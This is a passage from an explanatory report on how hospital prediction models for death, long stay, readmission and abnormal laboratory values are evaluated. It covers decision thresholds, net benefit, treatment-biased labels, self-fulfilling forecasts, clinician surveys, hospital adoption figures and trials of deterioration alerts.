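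If the calls prevent 5% of readmissions and a readmission costs $15,000, calling a patient who would otherwise be readmitted saves $750 on average. Subtracting the $75 cost of the calls gives a B of $675. H is $75, so the threshold is 75 / (675 + 75) = 10%. If the calls prevented only 2% of readmissions, the threshold would be 25%.

The hospital has two models. One comes from another hospital and ranks patients better, but it predicts only half of each patient's true risk. The other is local and well calibrated. Assuming bell-shaped scores, as in the earlier example, the results are roughly these:

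| Strategy | AUROC | Returning patients called | Other patients called | Net benefit per 1,000 patients | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call nobody | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Call everyone | – | 120 | 880 | 22 | $15,000 |
| Imported model | 0.77 | 57 | 119 | 44 | $29,600 |
| Local model | 0.74 | 90 | 360 | 50 | $33,800 |
| Imported model, recalibrated | 0.77 | 92 | 327 | 56 | $37,600 |

The imported model has the higher AUROC but the lower net benefit. Nurses who use it with a threshold of 10% call only patients whose true risk is above 20%, and miss many for whom a call would be worthwhile. Doubling its predictions makes it the best option, so a hospital should check calibration before rejecting a model that ranks patients well.

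Calibration matters less if the nurses have time for only 100 calls. They would start at the top of the list, so only the ranking would affect who gets called.

### A repeat potassium test

A model with a higher AUROC can still be less useful than its competitor after recalibration. Suppose a ward doctor can order an extra potassium test for the early hours instead of waiting for the morning round. Of 10,000 patients, 100 will have dangerously high potassium by then. The doctor would accept 49 needless tests to find one case early, which gives a risk threshold of 2%.

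Two well-calibrated models sort the patients into risk groups:

| Model | Group | Patients | High potassium | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad model, AUROC 0.82 | Highest | 2,500 | 80 | 3.2% |
| | Middle | 2,500 | 17 | 0.7% |
| | Lowest | 5,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Narrow model, AUROC 0.77 | Highest | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| | Everyone else | 9,400 | 40 | 0.4% |

The narrow model might identify patients with failing kidneys who take a drug that raises potassium, but provide little information about other patients. With either model, the doctor would test only the group with the highest predicted risk. The broad model finds 20 more cases than the narrow one but leads to 1,880 more unnecessary tests. That is 94 for each extra case, nearly twice as many as the doctor would accept.

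The best choice depends on the threshold. This table is a decision curve in numbers, with net benefit per 10,000 patients:

| Risk threshold | Test everyone | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 72 | 57 |
| 1% | 0 | 56 | 55 |
| 2% | −102 | 31 | 49 |
| 5% | −421 | 0 | 32 |

The broad model is better only when needless tests do very little harm. Much of its AUROC advantage comes from separating patients at 0.7% risk from those at 0.1%, which makes no difference to a doctor who would test neither group.

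### High risk and response to treatment

The call programme example assumed that calls prevent the same share of readmissions in every patient. In practice, the patients at highest risk may be the hardest to help. At $75 per patient, the calls pay for themselves only if they prevent more than 0.5 readmissions per 100 patients called. Suppose the effects differ like this:

| Patients | Chance of returning | Share of returns that calls prevent | Returns prevented per 100 patients called |
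|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer, with a specialist team | 40% | 1% | 0.4 |
| New to insulin | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Routine surgery | 4% | 5% | 0.2 |

Only the calls to patients new to insulin are worthwhile. Even a model that predicted readmission perfectly would direct the most calls per patient to the cancer group. To choose patients well, the hospital needs to know how much the calls would reduce each patient's risk of readmission. Each patient's record contains the outcome either with the calls or without them, so researchers can't use this reduction as an ordinary yes-or-no label. They have to estimate it by comparing similar patients who did and did not get the calls, preferably in a randomised trial.

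Some evidence suggests that preventable readmissions follow a different pattern from readmissions in general. In *Clinical characteristics and risk factors of preventable hospital readmissions within 30 days*, multidisciplinary meetings reviewed 1,120 readmissions and judged 125 (11%) potentially preventable. Having fewer earlier admissions was associated with preventable readmission, whereas many readmission models treat earlier admissions as a sign of high risk. Researchers can't easily switch to a label for preventable readmissions, because *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding* reports that attempts to identify them from coded data have missed many cases.

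For *Impactibility models*, Lewis interviewed representatives of 30 American organisations about finding high-risk patients whom preventive care can help. An organisation can prioritise diseases that respond well to such care, exclude patients unlikely to respond, or match the type of care to the patient. Lewis warns that these choices affect fairness and access. For example, a programme that excluded people who rarely answer the phone might exclude many people without stable housing.

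Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) also caution in *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* that the riskiest patients may benefit less from prevention. In a later trial, Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) offered low-risk patients support after discharge but found no statistically significant fall in readmissions.

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two ways of ranking patients in 9,266 high-risk adults on Medicaid in Washington State. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their predicted risk of emergency visits and hospital stays, while another switched to ranking them by how much the programme should reduce that risk. The switch was associated with 92 fewer such visits per 1,000 patient-months.

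This supports ranking by benefit, but not conclusively. The clinics were not randomised, and several of the researchers work for the company that runs the programme and earns money when hospital use falls. The model was also trained on past differences between patients who took part and those who did not, and people who agree to take part may differ from others in ways the data don't capture.

### Labels that reflect past treatment

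A label records what happened under the care the patient received. The woman with heart failure had a potassium of 5.8 on Monday afternoon and got a diuretic that evening. If the drug had worked better, her potassium might never have passed 7, in which case her label would have been "no" even though she had been in danger.

For a group of similar patients, the risk in the records is a mixture:

Recorded risk = share treated × risk with treatment + share untreated × risk without treatment

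Suppose a condition has a 40% risk of death without treatment and 5% with it, and doctors treat 90% of patients. The recorded risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. A model trained on these records would rank these patients below a group with a milder illness and a recorded risk of 10%. In an American project of the 1990s, a model trained on pneumonia records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care.

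Such a forecast is correct as a prediction of who will die under current care, and a hospital could use it to decide who needs attention beyond that care. It is dangerous if staff use it to decide who can do without the existing treatment. In the example, withdrawing treatment from the "low-risk" group would raise its risk from 8.5% to 40%.

### Forecasts that bring about their own outcomes

When staff act on a forecast, they can make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. It reserves the treatment for patients whom a model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it would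 have helped.

A hypothetical example shows the effect on the AUROC. The hospital has 100 patients with each type of tumour and used to treat them all.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours, alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model appears to have improved because the two groups now differ more.

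van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, which remains as common as before. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The AUROC stays the same or rises if treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group. The new rule is harmful if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefits or gives it to a group that it harms. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past records, so a good benchmark score offers no protection. In their simulations, harmful rules could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1, and this didn't require extreme treatment effects.

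If a hospital starts phoning patients whom a model rates as high-risk and the calls work, fewer of those patients are readmitted. Their readmission rate moves closer to that of other patients, so the model's AUROC can fall. A manager who monitored only the AUROC might then cancel a useful programme.

Calibration is hard to interpret for the same reason. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it, the hospital has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of those patients now survive. A calibration check would show that something had changed, but other changes in the hospital could produce a similar gap.

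Hospitals treat some patients and not others, a case that van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to future work. They recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the model and compare how patients fare. Of the four benchmark outcomes, death seems the most exposed to this problem, because if doctors limit intensive treatment when a model predicts death, the patient's death will seem to confirm the prediction.

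### Decisions behind the four outcomes

Each benchmark outcome has at least one plausible decision behind it, but the prediction time does not always suit that decision.

| Outcome | Possible decision | Who decides | Does the prediction time suit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Discuss the goals of care | Doctor, patient and family | Yes, at the first midnight or at 48 hours |
| Death in hospital | Call a rapid response team | Nurse or ward doctor | No, this needs frequent updates |
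| Long stay | Arrange rehabilitation or a nursing home early | Discharge planner | Yes, and the first midnight gives more notice than 48 hours |
| Readmission | Phone the patient at home | Care manager | Yes, at discharge or the midnight after it |
| Readmission | Check medicines before the patient leaves | Pharmacist or ward doctor | Only if the forecast comes before discharge, as in *PORTER* |
| Abnormal laboratory value | Change a drug | Ward doctor | Partly, at the first midnight |
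| Abnormal laboratory value | Order an extra test | Ward doctor | No, the Toronto window is too long and the EHRSHOT forecast comes too late |

A high predicted risk of death could be a reason for more treatment or for less, and a benchmark score can't show which would help. The review *Algorithmic prognostication in critical care* (2021) argues that intensive care models should be specific to a clinical action, follow the illness over time and address outcomes that matter to patients. A single forecast of death before discharge meets these requirements poorly. A family, for example, may care more about whether the patient will be able to live at home.

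The best performance measure for predictions of long stay depends on how they are used. A discharge planner needs to know which patients to start with, so ranking matters. A bed manager may only need the expected number of long stays. If 200 patients have an average predicted risk of 25%, about 50 would be expected to stay a week or more, and this estimate can be accurate even if the model ranks the patients badly.

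The five laboratory tasks concern different decisions. A doctor might lower the insulin dose to prevent low glucose, change the fluids for low sodium, stop a drug that raises potassium, have blood ready for low haemoglobin, or reconsider a blood thinner for low platelets. These actions have different harms and therefore different thresholds, so an average AUROC over the five tasks doesn't correspond to any one decision.

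Of the tasks discussed here, readmission and high potassium are linked to the most specific actions, but both would still need changes. A readmission task should state whether the action comes before or after discharge, and a potassium task should use a short window and a lower cut-off.

### Benchmark tasks as proxies

Benchmark designers can reply that they never meant their tasks to guide care. Such tasks can still be useful for comparing technical approaches, as Wornow and colleagues argue for EHRSHOT.

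But researchers usually also want to conclude that the model with the better benchmark score will do better on other tasks. That requires evidence that models rank similarly across tasks. Researchers could test this by scoring a set of models on both the usual tasks and separate tasks tied to decisions, then comparing the rankings. The rankings may differ, as in the Columbia results, where the best model on operational tasks came fifth on diseases. The comparison also needs many models, because with seven the rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

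The comparison should include net benefit over a range of thresholds that clinicians have agreed on, because the wrong model can have the higher AUROC even when the task is well chosen. Net benefit is fairly simple to calculate with the natural prevalences that Jeanselme and colleagues kept, but harder with EHRSHOT, where the sampling would inflate the predicted risks of rare outcomes.

Guo and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained models on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. They corrected each predicted risk p with the true prevalence b:

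Corrected risk = p / [p + (1 − p) × (1 − b) / b]

If the true prevalence is 1%, the formula corrects a predicted risk of 50% to 1%. EHRSHOT users could adjust this formula to the benchmark's sampling ratios, but that would not fully solve the problem, because Wornow and colleagues also selected patients specifically for the rare outcomes. A convincing test of the proxy defence would therefore use unselected patients from a hospital that did not contribute to the benchmark.

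## Surveys and interviews: what clinicians want predicted and what hospitals use

Decision theory can show when a forecast is worth acting on, but finding out which forecasts clinicians want and which ones hospitals use requires asking them. The studies of clinicians below all come from intensive care, while the figures on use cover whole hospitals.

### Severity and surprise

Eini-Porat, Amir and colleagues (*Tell me something interesting*, 2022) studied what intensive care clinicians need from prediction models. They interviewed clinicians, had them annotate recordings of vital signs such as heart rate, and asked them to rank forecasts by how much each would interest them. The models clinicians needed differed from those researchers usually build in which outcomes they should predict, how far ahead they should predict, and what it would take to evaluate and trust them.

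*Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* (2024) reports that the doctors and nurses in its study wanted to know how a patient's condition was likely to change and which patients to see first. They wanted this mainly to reduce their mental load, and less for help with decisions. A forecast can therefore help a nurse who is watching many patients even if it never changes a treatment. A calculation based on one action can easily miss this benefit.

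Eini-Porat, Eytan and Shalit (2024), in *Aiming for Relevance*, turned the rankings into formulas. Clinicians cared more about a forecast if the predicted state was severe or if they would not have expected it. Their interest rose steeply as a vital sign left its normal range and then levelled off, because a patient with an extreme value already has everyone's attention. For the upper limit of heart rate, a simplified version of the formula is

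f(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(y − h)))

Cost of an error = |f(actual) − f(forecast)|

Here y is the heart rate, h is the upper limit of normal and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose h is 110 beats per minute and k is 0.2. If the model forecasts 100 and the actual heart rate is 120, the loss is 0.76. If it forecasts 70 and the actual rate is 90, the loss is only 0.02, and if it forecasts 160 and the actual rate is 180, the loss is almost zero. All three forecasts are 20 beats per minute too low, so they would score the same on an ordinary measure of error.

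Another of their formulas covers surprise:

Cost = (expected slope − actual slope)² × |actual value − forecast value|

The expected slope is the recent trend carried forward, which is roughly what a nurse would assume without a model. The new formulas ignore errors when that trend continues, so forecasting what staff would have guessed doesn't improve a model's score. To check the approach, Eini-Porat, Eytan and Shalit asked three residents and a nurse to mark which stretches of 45 heart rate recordings would be important to predict. A model trained with the formulas did better on those stretches than one trained only to minimise ordinary error. The test was small, with four annotators, and the formulas cover vital signs rather than outcomes such as death.

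Researchers can still apply the same two criteria to the benchmark tasks. Death in hospital and potassium above 7 mmol/L are clearly severe, but many of these events may not be surprising. A patient who arrives with a massive brain haemorrhage and one who arrives with mild pneumonia count equally in the AUROC if both die, although the doctor would learn much more from a warning about the second. Researchers could measure surprise by asking doctors for their own estimates when the model makes its prediction and testing how much the model adds to them.

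Timescales differ too. In the 2024 study, Eini-Porat and colleagues grouped the data into half-hour steps because clinicians had asked for forecasts on roughly that scale. The hourly and five-minute forecasts in the older intensive care benchmarks are close to this, but a single midnight forecast for the rest of the stay is not.

### Targets that intensive care staff named

*Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* (D'Hondt, Ashby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 40 people at 17 hospitals and seven medical technology companies, conducted between May and December 2020. Two-thirds worked in Belgium. Seventeen were physicians and only four were nurses. The interviewers asked about current problems and wishes before showing their own design for a patient dashboard, so the design would not influence those answers.

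When they asked which uses of AI looked promising in intensive care, interviewees named these:

| Target | Times named |
|---|---|
| Sepsis | 10 |
| Trends in a patient's measurements | 5 |
| Kidney failure | 4 |
| General deterioration | 3 |
| Removing a breathing tube, or acute lung failure | 3 |
| Pressure inside the skull | 2 |
| Delirium | 2 |
| Unusual values | 2 |

No participant is reported to have named long stay or an abnormal laboratory value as something to predict. One mentioned death, but only to say that predicting it has limited use in intensive care. Two doubted the value of predicting kidney failure because doctors cannot yet reverse it. D'Hondt and colleagues argue that an early warning would still help with comfort and planning.

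Chinese intensive care specialists made similar choices. In the *Chinese experts’ consensus on the application of intensive care big data*, 94% agreed with a recommendation to build early-warning models for sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure.

EHRSHOT and the Toronto and Columbia task sets do not include sepsis, probably partly because it is hard to label. The record has no timestamp for its onset, and diagnosis codes miss many cases. Kidney injury would be easier to add because doctors define it partly by a rise in creatinine, a routine blood test. Creatinine is not among the five tests that EHRSHOT and the 2023 Toronto study share.

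#### Why D’Hondt and colleagues ruled out three benchmark tasks

After the interviews, D'Hondt and colleagues needed prediction models for experiments on how performance changes between settings. They ruled out predicting death, predicting length of intensive care stay and classifying patients' conditions, which are three of the four tasks in the benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues. They considered these tasks less relevant to medical care because the forecasts did not lead to an action, were too easy to learn, or both, but they accepted that forecasts of death, length of stay and readmission help with planning capacity and comparing hospitals afterwards.

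This is weaker evidence of clinicians' views than it may seem. Only the complaint about actions concerns usefulness at the bedside. The complaint about easiness concerns the experiments, since a task that any model can learn from little data would reveal few problems. D'Hondt and colleagues also based the exclusions partly on earlier technical work.

D'Hondt and colleagues trained models on Boston intensive care records from before the hospital changed its record system in about 2008, and tested them on later patients. The AUROC for kidney injury fell from 0.86 to 0.70, while the AUROCs for readmission fell by at most 0.03. A benchmark with only the readmission task would therefore have made the models' decline over time look minor. They describe kidney injury as uncommon, but 60% of the stays in their cohort met their definition of it, so rarity cannot explain the difference.

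They kept readmission partly for practical reasons. They searched public code for models that were clinically relevant, legally reusable and possible to run, and found only one, which predicted readmission to intensive care. Two senior intensivists had also defended predicting readmission, because patients with fast-moving illnesses such as sepsis need to return to intensive care quickly.

#### Ideas from a design workshop

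People may name familiar prediction targets in an interview because they don't know what else a model could do. *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* reports a different approach. Its team of 22 people, including ten healthcare experts, had data from 39 American intensive care units. Their first workshop started from clinicians' problems. More than a third of the ideas concerned clinical decisions, and another third concerned paperwork. Most of the ideas would have been hard to build, and only about half seemed useful.

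Before the second workshop, the team looked at everyday examples of AI that are useful without being very accurate, such as spam filters. The ideas became more varied. A nurse practitioner suggested separating "sick" patients from "busy" ones, since a patient with many wounds to dress can take more of a nurse's time than a sicker patient who needs few procedures. The team selected 12 ideas to develop, including:

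- ordering medicines from the pharmacy before staff ask for them
- assigning nurses to patients
- choosing the order in which doctors see patients on their rounds
- finding patients who may be ready to come off a ventilator

None of the 12 ideas is to predict death, a long stay, readmission or an abnormal laboratory value. The team chose ideas that suited its data and research interests rather than voting against those outcomes, and the examples had steered people away from high-stakes predictions. The list is therefore better evidence that clinicians can think of useful predictions outside the usual set than that they reject the usual ones.

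The team could not decide whether doctors should start rounds with the sickest patients or with those for whom the right treatment was least obvious. Predicting death might help rank patients by sickness, but ranking them by how unclear their treatment is requires a label for clinical uncertainty, which none of the benchmarks has.

### Doctors who wanted a readmission forecast

Readmission forecasts got much more support in the Netherlands. *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools* (van der Meijden, 2023) reports a survey answered by 64 of 93 physicians at two university hospitals in Leiden and Amsterdam. The survey was about Pacmed Critical, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of dying or returning to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. The hospitals had not yet introduced the tool.

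| Statement | Physicians who agreed |
|---|---|
| Readmission risk is important in my decision to discharge | 95% |
| A forecast of readmission could be of value in that decision | 92% |
| I would consult the forecast before deciding | 91% |
| I take bed availability into account | 73% |
| I have time to use the forecast | 69% |
| The decision to discharge is complex | 36% |

The survey probably overstates demand somewhat, because two Amsterdam intensivists had helped develop the tool, their colleagues had tested it, and the company's product owner helped write the questions. Amsterdam physicians were slightly more positive than those in Leiden, who had not helped develop it. More experienced intensivists were less convinced that AI could support their work.

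Differences in how the questions were asked probably explain much of the contrast with the Belgian interviews. D'Hondt and colleagues asked people to suggest targets, whereas the Dutch physicians judged a particular tool for a decision they make regularly. People may well agree that a forecast is valuable even if they had not thought to ask for it.

The support in the Dutch survey is also for a different task from the usual benchmark. Pacmed Critical makes its prediction while the doctor can still keep the patient in intensive care. The usual benchmark predicts a return to hospital within 30 days, and the prediction is often made after the patient has gone home. To test a model for the decision in the Dutch survey, researchers would need to make the prediction before the patient leaves intensive care and use a seven-day window.

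Clinicians on general wards may want different forecasts than intensive care staff do. Intensive care staff watch their patients almost continuously, so an early estimate of the risk of death may tell them little, but a ward doctor who sees a patient once a day could learn more from it.

### What American hospitals use

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's annual information technology survey. The answers were collected between April and October 2025 and weighted to represent the country. An estimated 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, which includes older statistical scores as well as machine learning, and 77% used generative AI. The most common single use of either type was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note (73%).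 Similarly, a third of the ideas in the first design workshop were about paperwork.

The share of hospitals reporting predictive AI integrated with their record system fell from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, but the fall may come from differences in method. The 2025 survey had separate questions about tools inside and outside the record system, and Richwine and colleagues counted "don't know" as not using AI, whereas the 2024 figure left those answers out. It is therefore hard to tell from these figures whether predictive AI is spreading.

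Analyses of the same survey give different estimates of the share of hospitals using predictive models. A *Health Affairs* study put it at 65% for 2023, according to Healthcare Dive. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) put it at 73% to 76% for 2023 and 2024, probably because the two studies excluded different hospitals. A difference of a few percentage points between years or studies therefore deserves little weight.

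The table sets the uses that hospitals reported in 2025 against the closest benchmark tasks.

| Hospital use, with the survey's examples | Hospitals | Closest benchmark task | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict risks for inpatients (sepsis, falls) | 70% | Death, abnormal laboratory values | Partial: similar purpose, different outcomes |
| Identify high-risk outpatients (readmission) | 59% | Readmission within 30 days | Good, if the forecast guides follow-up care |
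| Help interpret medical images | 55% | Chest X-ray findings in EHRSHOT | Weak: EHRSHOT models read the record, not the image |
| Schedule appointments and operating rooms | 53% | None | Gap |
| Simplify billing | 53% | None | Gap |
| Recommend treatments | 41% | Choosing the next step in EHR-Bench | Partial: the right answer is whatever staff did |
| Monitor health, for example with wearable devices | 39% | None | Gap |
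| No category | – | Long stay | Hospitals may use it, but the survey does not ask |

Of the four tasks, readmission matches the survey most clearly because it is given there as an example. However, the 59% also includes hospitals that look for other kinds of risk in outpatients. The 70% for inpatients could include hospitals that forecast death or high potassium, but it would also include a hospital that runs only a sepsis alarm.

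More hospitals reported using AI to predict inpatient risks (1,622) than reported using any predictive AI (1,605). The question about uses covered every type of AI, and some hospitals may have had a generative tool in mind. Some respondents may also have answered inconsistently.

The word "operational" can also mislead, because Huang and colleagues class readmission forecasts as clinical and only billing and scheduling as operational, while EHRSHOT classes readmission as operational. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals using machine learning rose by about 20 percentage points for billing and 14 for scheduling, but stayed roughly level for the clinical uses. A model's operational score in EHRSHOT therefore does not measure how well it handles billing or scheduling, the uses that were growing fastest.

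#### The case for operational tasks

These figures are evidence that some people outside research want operational forecasts. More than half of American hospitals look for high-risk outpatients, and at least two companies in the European studies offered software to support discharge from intensive care. Hospitals also buy tools that warn of deterioration or estimate discharge dates. At SickKids, some of the 74 tasks came from the hospital's own requests for data.

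Part of the disagreement is about who the user is. D'Hondt and colleagues mostly asked what would improve patient care, so they learned less about what bed managers and discharge planners need. Readers could judge a task's relevance more easily if the benchmark named its intended user.

### From stated wants to use and benefit

Of the 40 people whom D'Hondt and colleagues interviewed, 39 thought AI had potential in patient care, but none of the intensive care units had built it into their routine work. One unit had a device with built-in analysis that sat unused because nobody knew how to operate it. Interviewees blamed the lack of routine use on a lack of data, models that did not generalize to other hospitals, and forecasts that did not lead to an action.

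Hospitals may also use a forecast that few clinicians asked for. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2025, 74% had models from the company that supplies their record system. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with record systems from Epic, the market leader, were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than those with other suppliers, after adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics. Some hospitals may have switched on a readmission score because it was easy to add to software they already had. If so, the popularity of readmission forecasts partly reflects what suppliers offer, just as the benchmark tasks partly reflect what public data support.

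The survey also counts a model that runs on every ward the same as one that a single clinic is trying out. Each hospital's answers come from the person who knows most about its information technology, who may not know whether nurses read the scores. A more informative survey would ask which model the hospital runs, who receives its forecasts and what that person did after the last high-risk forecast.

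Many hospitals run models without checking all of them on their own patients. Huang and colleagues found that, among hospitals using models in 2023, 63% had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy and 45% for bias. In 2024 these shares rose to 71% and 57%, and 58% monitored all or most of their models after introducing them. Since about a quarter of hospitals used no models, about 43% of all hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for bias.

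Such checks usually compare forecasts with recorded outcomes, as a benchmark does. A hospital could find that its readmission model is accurate and unbiased even if just as many patients return as before.

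## Trials and deployed systems that act on these predictions

To find out whether fewer patients die or return, researchers have to compare patients whose staff acted on a forecast with similar patients whose staff did not. The benefit depends on the model's accuracy and on what happens next:

Events prevented = events expected × share flagged × share acted on × share that the action prevents

Suppose 100 patients will deteriorate. If the model flags 50 of them, staff act on 40% of those alerts, and acting prevents deterioration in a fifth of cases, the hospital prevents four deteriorations. A better model that flagged 60 would raise that to 4.8, while acting on 80% of the original model's alerts would raise it to eight.

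### A forecast of death at admission

In *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020) tested a task close to the benchmark in a working hospital. Their gradient-boosted trees estimate each adult's risk of dying before discharge, using only data from arrival up to the order to admit. They trained the model on 2014 and 2015 records from Duke University's main hospital. In 2019 they ran it there every morning for two months, on 5,273 new admissions, without showing clinicians the scores.

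The AUROC barely changed, from 0.87 on the older test data to 0.86 on the new admissions, but deaths fell from 3.0% to 1.6% of admissions. At a sensitivity of 60%, staff would have had to review about 12 flagged patients for each death, up from about eight.

The scores also arrived late because the hospital's reporting database started updating at midnight and took about four hours. The model therefore ran at 5 am, between 5 and 29 hours after admission. Benchmarks with a midnight prediction time omit this kind of delay, during which a patient can die or go home.

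Duke's clinicians wanted to have more conversations about the goals of care soon after admission. For a hospital with 100 admissions a day, the older test data give these workloads:

| Risk threshold | Deaths flagged | Alerts per day | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76% | 23.3 | 1.8 | 21.5 |
| 4% | 61% | 11.9 | 1.5 | 10.4 |
| 10% | 44% | 4.8 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 26% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

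A team with time for five conversations a day would have to use a threshold of about 10% and would miss more than half of the deaths. A more accurate model would help the team, but only if the doctors then had the conversations.

### Reminders to talk with cancer patients

In a University of Pennsylvania trial in cancer care, clinicians received an electronic reminder to discuss a patient's goals and wishes when a mortality prediction algorithm flagged that patient. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial's stepped-wedge design, in which groups of clinicians started receiving the reminders at different times, in random order. The reminders tripled the rate of these conversations in a study of nearly 15,000 patients, according to The ASCO Post's *Behavioral Nudges Combined With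 Machine Learning Mortality Estimates*.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 20,506 patients. The algorithm flagged 13.5% of 41,021 patient encounters for a high risk of death within 180 days, according to Physician's Weekly (2023). The University of Pennsylvania says the reminders it triggered quadrupled the rate of serious illness conversations and reduced aggressive chemotherapy near the end of life. But fewer than half of the patients had a conversation, as co-author Ravi Parikh acknowledged in Medical Xpress' *Machine learning-triggered reminders improve end-of-life care* (2023).

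This forecast differs from "death before discharge" in its window and its purpose. A patient who will die at home in four months is a positive case for the Pennsylvania algorithm but a negative one for the benchmark. The reminders are meant to help patients get care that fits their wishes, so they can succeed without preventing any deaths.

A later trial kept the forecast the same and varied the action. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* covers 4,450 patients, all at high risk of death within 180 days. The researchers randomly assigned clusters of patients to prompts for clinicians, prompts for patients, both or neither. Prompting both groups marginally improved on an active control, with a ratio of 1.55 for documented conversations. Since all the patients were at high risk, the result depended on whom the researchers prompted. In the earlier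 trial too, having more conversations with flagged patients would probably have achieved more than ranking patients slightly better.

### Alerts with a response team

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes an alert system used by the Kaiser Permanente health system in Northern California. Every hour, a logistic regression estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. The system raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%, which happens about once a day for every 35 patients.

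The alerts go to specially trained nurses at a remote site, not to ward staff. The remote nurses check the record and phone a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and contacts the doctor. The doctor can then start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for a palliative care consultation. Rapid response nurses are on duty 24 hours a day and have no regular patients.

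Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who crossed the alert threshold at hospitals with the system to patients who crossed it at hospitals that did not have the system yet.

| | With the system | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays that crossed the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Death within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
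| Admission to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |

After adjustment for severity of illness and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (confidence interval 10% to 22%). Among patients who never crossed the threshold, the death rate was about the same with or without the system, so there was no sign that the response teams had drawn care away from them.

The study wasn't a randomised trial, since Kaiser chose the rollout order for 16 of the 19 hospitals on practical grounds. Escobar also found no clear change in treatments or in how often staff checked vital signs, so it is uncertain which actions saved lives. A broader change in the hospitals' culture could explain part of the fall in deaths.

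The model's AUROC was only 0.82, and it missed about half of the patients who deteriorated. A better model could have helped here because the nurses were ready to respond to its alerts, but accuracy alone would not have been enough. In another hospital study that Escobar cites, nurses largely ignored an automated version of a standard warning score, and it changed neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care.

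#### One model at different hospitals

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studies the use of the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from the health-record supplier Epic, on four medical wards at one academic hospital. Patients just above the alert threshold should resemble those just below it, but only those above it trigger an alert. A sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is therefore evidence that the alert and the response to it had an effect.

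The alerts prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. In an analysis of 963 patients, the alerts lowered the risk of a rapid response call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points for patients at the alert threshold. The confidence interval was 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be small. The analysis also provides little evidence about the effect on patients far from the threshold.

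In a press release, RWJBarnabas Health (2026) describes the same index at 11 hospitals in New Jersey, where the highest scores automatically alerted rapid response teams. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, credits "the partnership around the algorithm" for the lower death rate.

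A rapid response call counts as a bad outcome in the first study and as part of the treatment in the second. EHRSHOT's task of predicting transfer to intensive care has a similar problem, because a transfer can mean that treatment failed or that staff acted in time.

### What randomised trials of alerts found

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of the randomised trials discussed here. One co-author is David Bates, whose 2014 list of uses for hospital data included spotting patients who were getting worse. The researchers randomly divided 74 hospital units into two groups. In one group, staff saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, showing the risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours.

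CONCERN bases its forecast on how nurses document their care, because nurses who are worried about a patient tend to record more. The icon lets doctors see that worry too.

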